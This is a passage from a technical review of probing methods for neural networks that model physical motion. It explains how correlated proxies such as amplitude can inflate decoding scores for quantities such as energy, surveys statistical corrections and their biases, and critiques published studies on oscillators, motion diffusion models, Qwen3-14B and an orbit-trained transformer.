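Narrow gaps inside the training range mattered less than wide ones. When the training speeds covered only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the speeds of balls that started in between drifted towards one of the trained ranges. With a smaller gap, the generator mostly kept the right speed. In collisions, it did well on unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by trained pairs and badly on pairs outside them.

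To test new combinations, the researchers used scenes with four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible sets, and kept 10 sets for testing. Human judges found 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the generator had trained on 6 sets, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more sets from the effect of more videos.

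The closest counterpart to the reversed test paired attributes one way in training and the other way in testing. After training on red balls and blue squares, the generator received opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases it kept the colour and changed the shape, turning a blue ball into a blue square, for example. When attributes were compared two at a time, the generator was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and shape. For example, if all the blue balls in training had been fast, slow blue balls sped up in testing. Predictions stayed accurate in a control with only red balls, which removed the conflict.

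The order may not carry over to other videos. The generator favoured size over velocity only slightly, and mostly at extreme values. Kang and colleagues suspect that it changes whichever attribute requires altering the fewest pixels. When they replaced the square with a ring, which takes many more pixels to turn into a ball, the generator no longer always favoured colour.

These experiments all test outputs rather than probes. A generator that turns a blue ball into a square may still have encoded the round shape in its activations before later layers overrode it, and only a probe could show this. When someone does probe such a network, its output errors provide the second check described above.

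### Networks trained on correlated factors

A network trained on correlated data can still encode a correlated quantity in its activations. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 image networks designed to store each property of a scene in a separate internal number. They made pairs of properties correlate, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. With the strongest correlation, the networks tended to spread the two properties over two numbers. One number tracked how size and angle rose together, and the other tracked departures from that pattern. A score for how hard the pair was to separate averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. In two other image datasets, the difference between correlated and uncorrelated pairs was only about 0.04.

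Both properties were still recoverable. One network that the researchers examined closely placed images with impossible combinations, such as a large object at a small angle, along an extension of the familiar pattern. A linear regression on 100 labelled images cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, but 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. This means a probe may still be able to separate energy and amplitude after correlated training data has mixed them, provided that the correlation was imperfect.

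In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke and Vicol (2021) point out that forcing the parts of a representation to be independent conflicts with data in which the properties are correlated. They require independence only once the properties' values are known, which removes links between the parts that the data do not explain. On images of digits and faces, networks trained this way performed better when the correlation changed.

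*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that being able to decode properties does not guarantee success on unseen combinations of them. But if the activations are a sum of separate contributions from each property, and these contributions are linearly independent, a linear classifier needs training examples from only two combinations per value. With ten values of each of two properties, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The three springs on the diagonal supply only one combination per value.

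*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tested this on pretrained image networks, using linear probes fitted on 10% of all combinations. The probes were more accurate on unseen combinations when the network's activations were closer to such a sum. A linear probe for energy can therefore fail on new pairings of stiffness and amplitude even if it did not use a proxy, because the activations may encode one quantity differently depending on the value of the other.

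## Correcting for confounds in data already collected

Researchers cannot control the correlations in recorded videos and archived activations, and they may have too few trajectories to build a reversed-correlation test. Statistical corrections can then estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the proxies. These corrections all depend on trajectories in which target and proxy diverge, and each has its own characteristic error.

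### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together with a third held constant. Let y be the target, z the proxy and p the probe's prediction. The researcher fits a straight line from z to y and another from z to p, keeps what the lines fail to explain, and correlates the two remainders. The result is

r(y, p | z) = (r_yp − r_yz r_pz) / √((1 − r_yz²)(1 − r_pz²)).

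In the dataset with independently drawn stiffness and amplitude, log energy and log amplitude correlate at 0.89. Suppose a network encodes only amplitude, with a little noise, and the probe's prediction correlates with log amplitude at 0.90. The prediction then correlates with log energy at 0.89 × 0.90, or 0.80, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network encodes energy. But the partial correlation, controlling for log amplitude, is zero because its numerator is 0.80 − 0.89 × 0.90. If the network instead encodes energy with the same amount of noise, the raw correlation with log energy is 0.90 and the partial correlation is 0.68.

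With amplitude held constant, log energy varies only with log stiffness, so the partial correlation tests whether the prediction rises with stiffness among springs of equal amplitude.

A partial correlation of zero does not explain why the raw correlation existed. In *Effects of Environment on the Star Formation Histories and Shapes*, Mercado, Giraud Calderon and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,720 simulated galaxies and found that those under stronger tidal influence from their neighbours tend to be rounder. At fixed formation time, this correlation was no longer significant in the lightest galaxies, while a modest one remained in galaxies of intermediate mass. Formation time could be a confound in the lightest group, but it could also be a step in the causal process, if neighbours make galaxies form their stars earlier and early formation makes them rounder.

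### Noisy proxies and curved relations

The correction assumes the researcher knows the proxy exactly. A simulator supplies exact amplitudes, but amplitudes estimated from video contain errors. If λ is the share of the measured amplitude's variance that comes from the true amplitude, the numerator of the partial correlation for the amplitude-only network becomes (1 − λ) r_yz r_pz instead of zero. With 10% measurement noise, the partial correlation is 0.29.

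The false remainder grows as the network's encoding of amplitude improves. If the network encodes amplitude exactly, the partial correlation is 0.53 when the measurement noise is 10% and 0.20 when it is 1%. This happens because the activations contain the part of the true amplitude that the researcher's measurement missed, and that part still predicts energy.

Curved relations can cause larger errors. For example, a network might encode the squared amplitude of a single spring, in a dataset where amplitudes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A straight line in amplitude explains 94% of the variance in both energy and the network's readout. The remaining 6% is the same curve in both, so their partial correlation controlling for amplitude is 1. A researcher could take this as perfect evidence that the network encodes energy, even though energy and squared amplitude are proportional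 in this dataset. The remedy is to hold squared amplitude constant too, and more generally to include the same squares, products and logarithms as in the proxy baseline.

### Removing the proxies by regression

Confound regression applies the same idea to the activations before anyone fits a probe. If h_j is the column of values of activation j and Z holds the proxies and a constant, the corrected activation is

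h_j − Zβ̂_j, with β̂_j = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀh_j.

The probe then receives only the part of the activations that the proxies could not predict linearly. This correction is severe. If an activation encodes log energy exactly, removing log amplitude leaves log stiffness, which predicts log energy with an R² of only 0.20. That is then the highest possible score, and a reader who expects a score near 1 would wrongly call it weak. Removing log amplitude from the target as well restores the maximum to 1.

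### Matching and reweighting

Matching, also called counterbalancing, keeps a subset of the data in which the target and proxy are uncorrelated. It requires trajectories with similar energies at different amplitudes, which the dataset may not contain. When stiffness and amplitude each vary by a factor of two, the springs with the smallest amplitude have energies between 1 and 2 units and those with the largest have energies between 4 and 8, so no trajectory in one group has a match in the other.

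*Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem in predicting a person's strength from brain data, with sex as the confound. Keeping only men and women of matching strength would discard much of the data at both ends of the scale. This would reduce statistical power and narrow the range of strengths the model trains on.

Reweighting keeps every trajectory but counts some more than others. The weight

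w = p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)

is the frequency that a pair of values would have if target and proxy were independent, divided by its actual frequency. Trajectories that go against the correlation get large weights. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which shrinks as the weights become more unequal. If the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, the weighted data are worth about 71% of the original sample. At correlations of 0.5 or more, the weights have infinite variance, so a few rare trajectories can dominate the result however large the dataset is. At 0.89, reweighting is not a serious option.

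### How regression and matching bias the score

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) tested both methods on brain scans from 122 women and 95 men. The decoder predicted gender from local brain structure. The confound was overall brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6 and by itself predicted gender well above chance. A successful correction should therefore have lowered the decoder's score, but not below chance.

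Matching biased the decoder's accuracy upward. The researchers removed 40–46% of the participants to make brain size and gender nearly uncorrelated, but accuracy often rose because this tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the decoder misclassified 75% of the removed cases and 20% of the rest.

Regressing the confound out of the whole dataset before cross-validation biased the decoder's score downward, in some analyses to significantly below chance. When a confound closely follows the target, removing it leaves each feature with almost no correlation with the target across the whole dataset. If a feature still correlates positively with the target in the training data, it has to correlate negatively in the test data, so the decoder learns a rule that is wrong on the test data. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure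 noise and a confound identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%.

The solution was to estimate β̂ on each fold's training data and apply it unchanged to that fold's test data. Scores were then lower than without correction but still above chance, and in simulations without any signal they stayed at chance. In the journal version (2019), Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods tested, only this one appeared to control for confounds properly. The bias may also have affected earlier results. They suggest that it could explain why one group could no longer decode task rules at all after correcting for reaction time.

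Regressing out a confound can fail when the probe is flexible, even if the regression is fitted separately in each cross-validation fold. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found that linear regression can add information about the confound to the features it is meant to remove it from. They used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the speech of 126 people. Regressing each person's depression score out of the speech features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. When they first shuffled the features so that they held no information about the diagnosis, the AUROC after regression was still 0.84.

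The mechanism is easy to see in a network whose activations are often exactly zero, as they are after some common types of layer. Subtracting the fitted contribution of amplitude turns each zero into the negative of that contribution, which is an exact function of amplitude. A flexible probe can learn to recognise the rows where this happens. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, but they don't rule it out.

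A score that rises after correction is a warning sign of leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. Repeating the correction on shuffled activations can expose the problem, although Hamdan and colleagues constructed a case that this check missed. The researcher can also try to decode the proxy from the corrected data. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested whether brain scans predicted sex and recruitment site before and after each correction. For springs, the researcher would fit a flexible probe for amplitude to the corrected activations and hope for an R² of about 0.

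### Variance partitioning and conditional probes

Variance partitioning leaves the activations unchanged and compares how much variance the activations alone, the proxies alone, and both together explain on the same held-out data. This splits the explained variance into a part unique to the activations, a part unique to the proxies, and a part they share.

- Only the activations explain: R²(both) − R²(proxies)
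- Only the proxies explain: R²(both) − R²(activations)
- Either can explain: R²(activations) + R²(proxies) − R²(both)

When log amplitude is the only proxy for log energy, all three scores for an amplitude-only network are 0.80, so the whole 0.80 is shared. A network that encodes energy scores 1, 0.80 and 1, so 0.20 is due to the activations alone and 0.80 is shared. No calculation can determine which source the shared part came from. A network that stores amplitude and stiffness separately also scores 1, 0.80 and 1, so the method cannot distinguish it from one that has combined them into energy.

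The shared part can be negative. In the earlier example, the score for log energy was 0 from mass alone, 0.83 from maximum speed alone, and 1 from both together, so the shared part is 0 + 0.83 − 1 = −0.17. Subtracting one score from the other would also be misleading. If the activations hold only mass and the baseline is maximum speed, the activations score 0.83 below the baseline, even though adding them to the baseline raises the score to 1.

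Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring that contribution directly. With B for the baseline and h for the activations, their conditional probe compares

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the held-out score, the square brackets join two lists of inputs, and the zeros fill the place of the activations. For the network that holds only mass, the result is 1 − 0.83, or 0.17. With R² as the score, it is the part that variance partitioning assigns to the activations alone.

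Snoek and colleagues advise against adding confounds to a decoder's inputs, and *Confounds in neuroimaging* does too. Their objection applies to the combined score, which rises when the confounds help prediction, even if the brain data add nothing. A conditional probe avoids this problem by subtracting the score obtained from the confounds alone.

Hewitt and colleagues developed the method for language models, using each word's context-free representation as the baseline. In ELMo, an early language model, the ordinary comparison showed information about parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits in the first context-sensitive layer to 0.16 in the second. The conditional probe showed a smaller fall, from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word itself already supplied.

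A positive result may still come from an unlisted proxy, as with mass above, or from information that the baseline contains in a form that is harder to use.

### Conditional probes on generated human motion

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, shows how much the result can depend on how carefully the baseline is chosen. The networks are diffusion models that generate human movement from a text prompt. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, estimating the finished motion at every step.

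Ghorbani expected to find physical information in the activations that this estimate did not yet show, as studies of video generators had reported. But a network computes its estimate from the activations, the noisy input and, in one of the models, the text, so the estimate cannot contain information that these lack. A probe on the activations may beat a simple readout of the estimate only because the same information is easier to read from the activations, so the baseline should be a well-tuned readout of the estimate.

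The study covers three trained networks, MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, one with 50 denoising steps and the other with 1,000. Each network generated 3,000 motions from 250 prompts, for a total of 9,000. Because few of these included a falling body, each network also generated 2,940 motions from prompts about jumping and similar movements. Ghorbani calculated the labels from the joint positions in the finished motion. Balance is the distance from the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, to the edge of the area supported by the feet. A frame counts as flight when no foot touches the ground, and the fall rate is the downward acceleration of an airborne body.

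A fifth of the way through denoising in the 50-step MDM, the activations predicted final balance better than the estimate did under the usual comparison. A linear probe on the best layer had an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the balance calculated directly from the estimate and 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate.

Ghorbani then gave every readout the same choice of linear models and small neural networks, tuned on held-out prompts. The readout of the estimate also received the physical quantities calculated from it. The combined readout could use the estimate alone, so that extra inputs would not lower its score just by making it harder to fit. The results below are also from a fifth of the way through, and are given as R² for balance and fall rate, and as AUROC for flight.

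| Target | Network | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0 |
| Flight | MDM, 50 steps | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Flight | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.000 |
| Flight | MotionDiffuse | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.939 | −0.004 |
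| Fall rate, jump prompts | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | +0.077 |
| Fall rate, jump prompts | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | +0.076 |
| Fall rate, jump prompts | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | +0.025 |

For balance and flight, no layer of any network added more than 0.01 to R². To check that the method could detect a real effect, Ghorbani ran a positive control on the 50-step MDM, adding an artificial signal to the activations. The signal was built from the errors of the estimate's readout and sized to raise R² by a known amount. For balance, a signal sized to raise a linear readout's R² by 0.005 produced a measured gain of 0.013, while the real layer produced none.

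The control also exposed a weakness in the AUROC for flight, which was already near its maximum and barely changed even when the artificial signal was four times as large. A second score, which compares only motions generated from the same prompt at the same frame, did detect the signal. This comparison also removes what the prompt and the timing could add on their own. The real layer didn't improve the second score either, so the conclusion about flight is based mainly on this second score.

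The fall rate of jumps is the exception. In the 50-step MDM, the gain of about 0.08 persisted when Ghorbani gave the readout the text prompt, and it was 0.07 on frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air. The gain was similar in comparisons within the same prompt and frame, but in the 1,000-step version this stricter comparison reduced it to 0.02. In MotionDiffuse, the gain disappeared in one of two refits. It also faded during denoising in both versions of MDM, to 0.04 two fifths of the way through and less than 0.02 at three fifths. MDM's activations therefore seem to carry some information about the fall before it can be read from the estimate. It is unclear whether they encode the fall rate itself or something correlated with it.

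Ghorbani also found a confound in the original gravity label. The label covered all airborne bodies, including those that hovered without falling, a common fault in generated motion. In the main MDM data, 76–83% of the labelled frames came from hovering bodies. A layer of the 50-step MDM predicted this label with an R² of 0.82, but it was mostly separating hovering from falling. Predicting how fast bodies fell was much harder, as the table shows.

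The amount of training data could also reverse the comparison. With only 25 training prompts, the balance calculated from the estimate scored 0.78, higher than the tuned readouts of the estimate (0.76) and the layer (0.62). With 200 prompts, both tuned readouts scored higher than the calculated balance. The gain from adding the layer stayed at about zero throughout, which is a good reason to report it instead of the difference between two separate scores. A more powerful readout might still find something in the layers that these models missed.

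### Predicting the activations from the quantities

An encoding probe reverses the direction and predicts the activations from all candidate quantities at once. Shen and colleagues fit a ridge regression from the full list, remove one quantity or group of quantities, refit, and record how much the unexplained variance rises:

contribution of q = R²(all quantities) − R²(all except q).

Suppose the candidates are log energy and log amplitude, and an activation encodes log amplitude. Removing log energy from the candidates changes nothing, while removing log amplitude leaves 20% of the activation's variance unexplained. If the activation encodes log energy instead, the results swap.

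The method can also help distinguish a network that encodes only energy from one that encodes amplitude and stiffness separately, which variance partitioning cannot do. The researcher predicts each activation from log amplitude and log stiffness and compares the two weights. Log energy is, up to a constant, log stiffness plus twice log amplitude, so if the network encodes only energy, the weight on log amplitude is twice the weight on log stiffness for every activation that responds to either. If the ratio differs between activations, the network encodes amplitude and stiffness separately. This works only if the activations are roughly linear in the two logarithms.

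Including energy, amplitude and stiffness together would make it impossible to separate their contributions. Any two of the logarithms determine the third, so removing one of them doesn't worsen the fit, and all three contributions are zero.

A feature's contribution and its decodability can differ widely. In a speech network fine-tuned to identify speakers, Shen and colleagues found that a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with some accuracy, but the features describing those sounds explained almost none of the variance there. In BERT, a text model, grammatical features contributed even with word meanings in the list, so correlation with particular words does not fully explain why grammar is decodable. A network may still use a quantity that contributes little, since a few activations out of hundreds may be enough to carry it. The size of a contribution also depends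 on how many numbers describe each feature, which makes rankings between features less reliable.

### Quantities that never varied apart

All these methods become less precise as the correlation between target and proxy rises. In a linear regression that includes both, the variance of the estimated weight on energy is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.89 and 50 at 0.99, so a dataset with the higher correlation needs about ten times as many independent trajectories for the same precision.

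When two quantities have a correlation of 1, more trajectories from the same system can't separate them. With one spring and one mass, log energy is twice log amplitude plus a constant, so holding amplitude fixed leaves no variation in energy to correlate with the probe's prediction. Regressing out one quantity also removes the other. Matching fails because no two trajectories have equal amplitudes and different energies, and reweighting can't give weight to combinations that never occurred. Variance partitioning assigns all the explained variance to the shared part, a conditional probe with amplitude in its baseline gains nothing over that baseline, and an encoding probe can swap one quantity for the other without losing accuracy. Any apparent remainder comes from measurement noise, nonlinearity that the correction missed or numerical error. Separating energy from amplitude requires trajectories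 from a second spring with a different stiffness.

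## Decoding results in networks that model trajectories

Published studies of networks that predict motion often report high decoding scores, but few measured how accurately the target quantity could be predicted from its proxies alone. Several of the studies also tested whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

### An oscillator study with three rival quantities

In an early example, Kantamneni and colleagues (2024) studied oscillators with varied frequencies, time steps and starting states. To find out which numerical method their transformers had learned, they probed for the quantity that each of three candidate methods would have to calculate.

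All three quantities come from the matrix A that converts position and velocity into their rates of change. Without friction, its rows are (0, 1) and (−ω₀², 0). For a time step Δt, the first method needs AΔt, the second needs powers of it such as (AΔt)³, and the third needs the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), which advances the motion by exactly one step. The best probe scores for these quantities were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84, respectively.

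AΔt, (AΔt)³ and e^(AΔt) are confounded because all three depend only on ω₀ and Δt. For example, A² equals −ω₀² times the identity matrix, so (AΔt)³ is −(ω₀Δt)² times AΔt. A probe could therefore find all three in a network that calculates only one. The researchers tested this by building artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes for the other two quantities scored about as well on these as on the real networks, so the scores of 0.66 and 0.67 are roughly what we would expect if the networks calculated only e^(AΔt).

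The researchers also intervened by replacing the activations with values reconstructed from one of the three quantities. With e^(AΔt), 18 of 25 networks still predicted better than a constant guess, compared with 11 of 25 for each of the others. Reconstructing the activations with a different time step or frequency shifted the predictions towards the altered value, most reliably for e^(AΔt). This is fairly strong evidence that the networks use something close to the matrix exponential, although the researchers don't rule out that they also use other methods. With friction, the three scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54, and the study reports no successful intervention.

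### Energy that the next prediction ignores

Liao and Cao ask the same question about energy and other conserved quantities. Their test changes the activations along a single direction:

1. Fit a linear probe for energy and rescale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction û.
2. Choose two states of the system, a target s and a donor s′.
3. Replace the target's component along û with the donor's and leave everything else alone, so that the activations become h(s) + û(û·h(s′) − û·h(s)).
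4. Let the network finish its calculation and record how much its output changes.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and correlate the change in output with the difference in energy between donor and target.

This correlation is the transfer measure, τ. It is near 1 if the output follows the donor's energy and near 0 if changes in the output have no linear relation to that energy.

The main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle and angular velocity and predicts their next values. Energy is decodable with an R² of 1.00, but τ is −0.01. When the researchers trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to predict the turning angle, τ rose to 0.97. They conclude that the network represents energy but does not use it to predict the next state. The angle and angular velocity already determine that state, so the network can predict it without using energy.

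They repeated the test on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flow.

| System | Quantity | R² | τ, next state | τ, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit (coil and capacitor) | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
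| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The R² values do not show that the networks represent energy rather than a proxy. In the mechanical systems, only the state varied, so the pendulum's turning angle is interchangeable with its energy. Energy is also a fixed function of the two inputs, and even an untrained network can make such a function linearly decodable. The study reports no untrained network for comparison.

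For a single pendulum, a quantity that leaves out part of the energy can still correlate strongly with the total. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a conserved quantity from a list of simple terms, with some guidance from the true energy. After a short training run, the quantity it found consisted mostly of the squared angular velocity and missed the potential energy, yet its squared correlation with energy was 0.78. A longer run with more data raised this to 0.9998.

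### What the transfer measure can miss

The high values for the new readouts are not very surprising, because Liao and Cao trained each readout to output the conserved quantity or an equivalent, so it had to depend on activations that carry that quantity. A τ of 0.97 mainly confirms that the intervention can change an output that depends on energy. It doesn't show that the original network would have used energy for some other task. A more conservative estimate for the pendulum was much lower, at 0.17, but still clearly above zero.

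The values near 0 could have more than one cause. Networks often store a quantity in several directions, so overwriting one direction may leave usable copies. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and found the same lack of effect on the pendulum when they overwrote 5 or 16 directions.

Symmetry is a more serious problem, because a pendulum swinging left has the same energy as its mirror image swinging right. If raising the energy component makes the network predict faster motion in both cases, the predicted angular velocity rises for one and falls for the other, and the changes cancel in the correlation. The comparison with a random direction appears to use the same kind of average slope, so it could miss the effect too. A better test would correlate energy with the change in predicted speed, regardless of which way the pendulum swings.

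Linear momentum behaves differently because it is a weighted sum of velocities, which the network outputs directly, so overwriting the momentum direction changes the output whether or not the network uses momentum itself. For two masses joined by a spring, the study reports a τ of −1.02, which must be an error or a different statistic because a correlation cannot go below −1. An appendix gives −0.69 for the same case. Liao and Cao treat this result as confounded.

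They then changed the output to asinh(P), which always rises with momentum P but flattens at large values, and τ became +0.60. They attribute the reversal to the output's algebraic form alone, but the task also changed, from predicting the next state to predicting a function of momentum. Their summary table gives a τ of 1.00 when the target is momentum itself, which suggests that changing the task is enough to make τ positive. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

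In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, a linear probe decoded energy with an R² of only 0.13, a rare low score. The table's figure of 0.99 seems to come from a different network, which was trained to output energy. If so, the next-state network isn't an example of energy that is decodable but unused, because the probe could barely decode it. The wave equation is linear, so predicting the next state takes only weighted sums, whereas calculating energy requires squaring. The network still has all the information needed to calculate energy, but its training doesn't reward doing so.

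In their last experiment, Liao and Cao test whether τ predicts how networks perform on unfamiliar data. They used twelve networks on a task with a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the test. The relevant conserved quantity was decodable with an R² of 1.00 in all twelve. On data outside the training range, six networks had an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six had 1.00. The τ for the new readout minus the τ for the next state averaged −0.13 in the first group and 0.66 in the second.

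Across the twelve networks, this difference correlates with accuracy at 0.97, but the networks form two distinct groups, and any measure that separates them would correlate strongly. The experiment does show that a perfect decoding score can coexist with complete failure outside the training range. Liao and Cao don't say whether the shortcut and the conserved quantity were still correlated in the probe's data. If they were, some of the probes may have been reading the shortcut.

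Bukowski and colleagues similarly found that a network that generates trajectories step by step can predict accurately but still get the physics wrong. On the pendulum, its mean squared error was 0.00034, but energy fluctuated about 36,000 times as much within its trajectories as within the simulated ones, even though the researchers used learned conserved quantities to guide the generation.

### Energy in a language model that forecasts springs

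Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for a representation of energy in Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model. They simulated three masses in a row, joined by two springs, and varied the masses, stiffnesses, rest lengths and starting states. The model received only the masses' positions, as text, for between 32 and 512 past time steps. For each of the next 32 steps, they gave it the true positions of the first two masses, and it predicted the position of the third.

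Just before the model generated each answer, the researchers recorded 5,120 activations at each of 11 depths. They correlated each activation separately with total energy, kinetic energy, potential energy and other quantities, without fitting a probe, and plotted the 30 strongest correlations at each depth. Energy correlated with activations more strongly than random numbers did, and the correlations grew with the length of the history. A revised version of the paper (2026) adds further tests.

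The model cannot determine the total energy of these systems from its input. Before turning the positions into text, Song and colleagues shifted each mass's series of positions and divided it by a value close to its own maximum. A swing of a centimetre and one of a metre can therefore produce the same digits. Positions don't determine the absolute masses either, as explained earlier. The model could still infer a quantity correlated with energy, such as frequency, since stiffer springs tend to raise both.

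Sample size is another concern. The correlations come from two separate groups of 20 trajectories, one with successful forecasts and one with failed ones. Each group has 640 rows but only 20 different total energies, so the effective sample size can be as low as 20.

With so few energies and so many activations, some activations will correlate strongly with energy by chance. If all 5,120 were unrelated to energy, independent of one another and constant within each trajectory, the best would typically reach an absolute correlation of about 0.75, and the thirtieth best about 0.59. If only 500 activations varied independently, the best would still reach about 0.67. Activations that also change during a trajectory would correlate more weakly. If half of each activation's variance were within trajectories, the best of the 5,120 would reach about 0.53.

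The random baseline is only useful if it has the same structure as energy. Song and colleagues say that they drew the random values on the same scale as energy, but not whether they drew one per trajectory or a new one at every step. This makes a large difference:

| How the random values are drawn | Independent values | Typical best correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Once per trajectory, like energy | 20 | Up to about 0.75 |
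| Anew at every time step | 640 | About 0.15 |

The researchers report that the random values did not correlate substantially with the activations, which suggests that they drew a new value at every step. In that case, energy could beat the baseline simply because it stays constant within each trajectory. A control that permutes values across whole trajectories and selects the best activation again after each shuffle would avoid this problem.

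Kinetic and potential energy vary within a trajectory, so this problem affects them less. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy. For a single mass on a spring, the Lagrangian equals −E cos(2ω₀t + 2φ), so it rises and falls twice per oscillation. An activation that tracks only phase would correlate with the Lagrangian without containing any information about E. Three coupled masses move in a more complicated way, but phase is still an obvious proxy for the Lagrangian.

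Song and colleagues give two arguments that the model does more than copy its input. The first is that correlations with displacement follow a different pattern from correlations with energy. Correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones, and they tended to peak in the middle layers. Correlations with the third mass's displacement were higher for failed forecasts and stayed roughly level across the layers. This is evidence against displacement as the proxy, but not against frequency or phase.

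The researchers acknowledge that the differences between successful and failed forecasts may be specific to one kind of failure, because most of the failed forecasts had collapsed to a nearly constant position. The differences were less clear for total energy than for the other energy quantities.

Their second argument uses attribution, an estimate of how much each activation contributes to the output. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted digits, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that activation. They then grouped the activations by their correlation with energy and found that, for successful forecasts, groups with higher correlations had higher attribution in the middle layers. Correlation with displacement or velocity generally had no such relationship with attribution.

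This makes it more likely that the energy-correlated activations matter to the forecast. It does not establish what they represent, because activations that carry frequency or phase could also correlate with energy and contribute to the forecast. The method also estimates the effect of small changes, whereas Liao and Cao replaced one energy with another. Song and colleagues considered such an intervention but found no clear way to construct a direction that would steer the model along a physical quantity.

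### Force in a network trained on orbits

The best-known negative result concerns force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, which varied in orbit size, orbit shape and the masses of their stars and planets. The input contained the positions of all bodies. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

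Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics by fine-tuning it, which means training the whole network further on a new task. They reasoned that a network that has learned the underlying physics should need only a few examples to predict a related quantity correctly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the direction and relative strength of the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the time steps as examples. Its predictions for the other time steps were poor.

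In another experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. All five were wrong, and three did not include the distance. The same search found the correct law in the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

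That comparison model had an important advantage, because positions do not reveal a planet's own mass. In the study's sampling ranges, planet mass varies by a factor of 10,000 and accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the force. The fine-tuned network could learn about a planet's mass only from two labelled time steps that the researchers included for each test system, so the task is partly memorisation.

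Hidden mass doesn't explain all the failures. In the solar-system experiment, Vafa and colleagues divided the forces on each planet by the largest one, which removes both masses from the target. The positions are then enough to determine the target, but the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits around their common centre in principle reveal both masses. The formula from that network was also wrong, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

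Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and reached a different conclusion. They left the network frozen and fitted a linear probe for force on its tenth block of layers. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw input and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. They argue that the network had already encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed that encoding.

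Internò and colleagues then examined the neurons whose weights had changed most. Among these neurons, the highest correlation with a planet's speed or distance from its star fell by about 0.15 after fine-tuning, while the correlation with mass did not change. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass. They argue that such narrow data led the network to discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass.

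This mechanism is plausible but not well established. The information may be spread across many neurons, so a drop of 0.15 in the best single neuron does not show that it is gone. A star mass that never varies cannot predict differences in force, so a shortcut would need something that varies, such as a planet's mass, which could identify the planet. The study is also inconsistent about whether the network kept mass. According to the main text it did, but according to an appendix it did not need to, because there was only one star mass. In Vafa's experiment with thousands of solar systems, star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, so a single star mass cannot explain those five wrong formulas.

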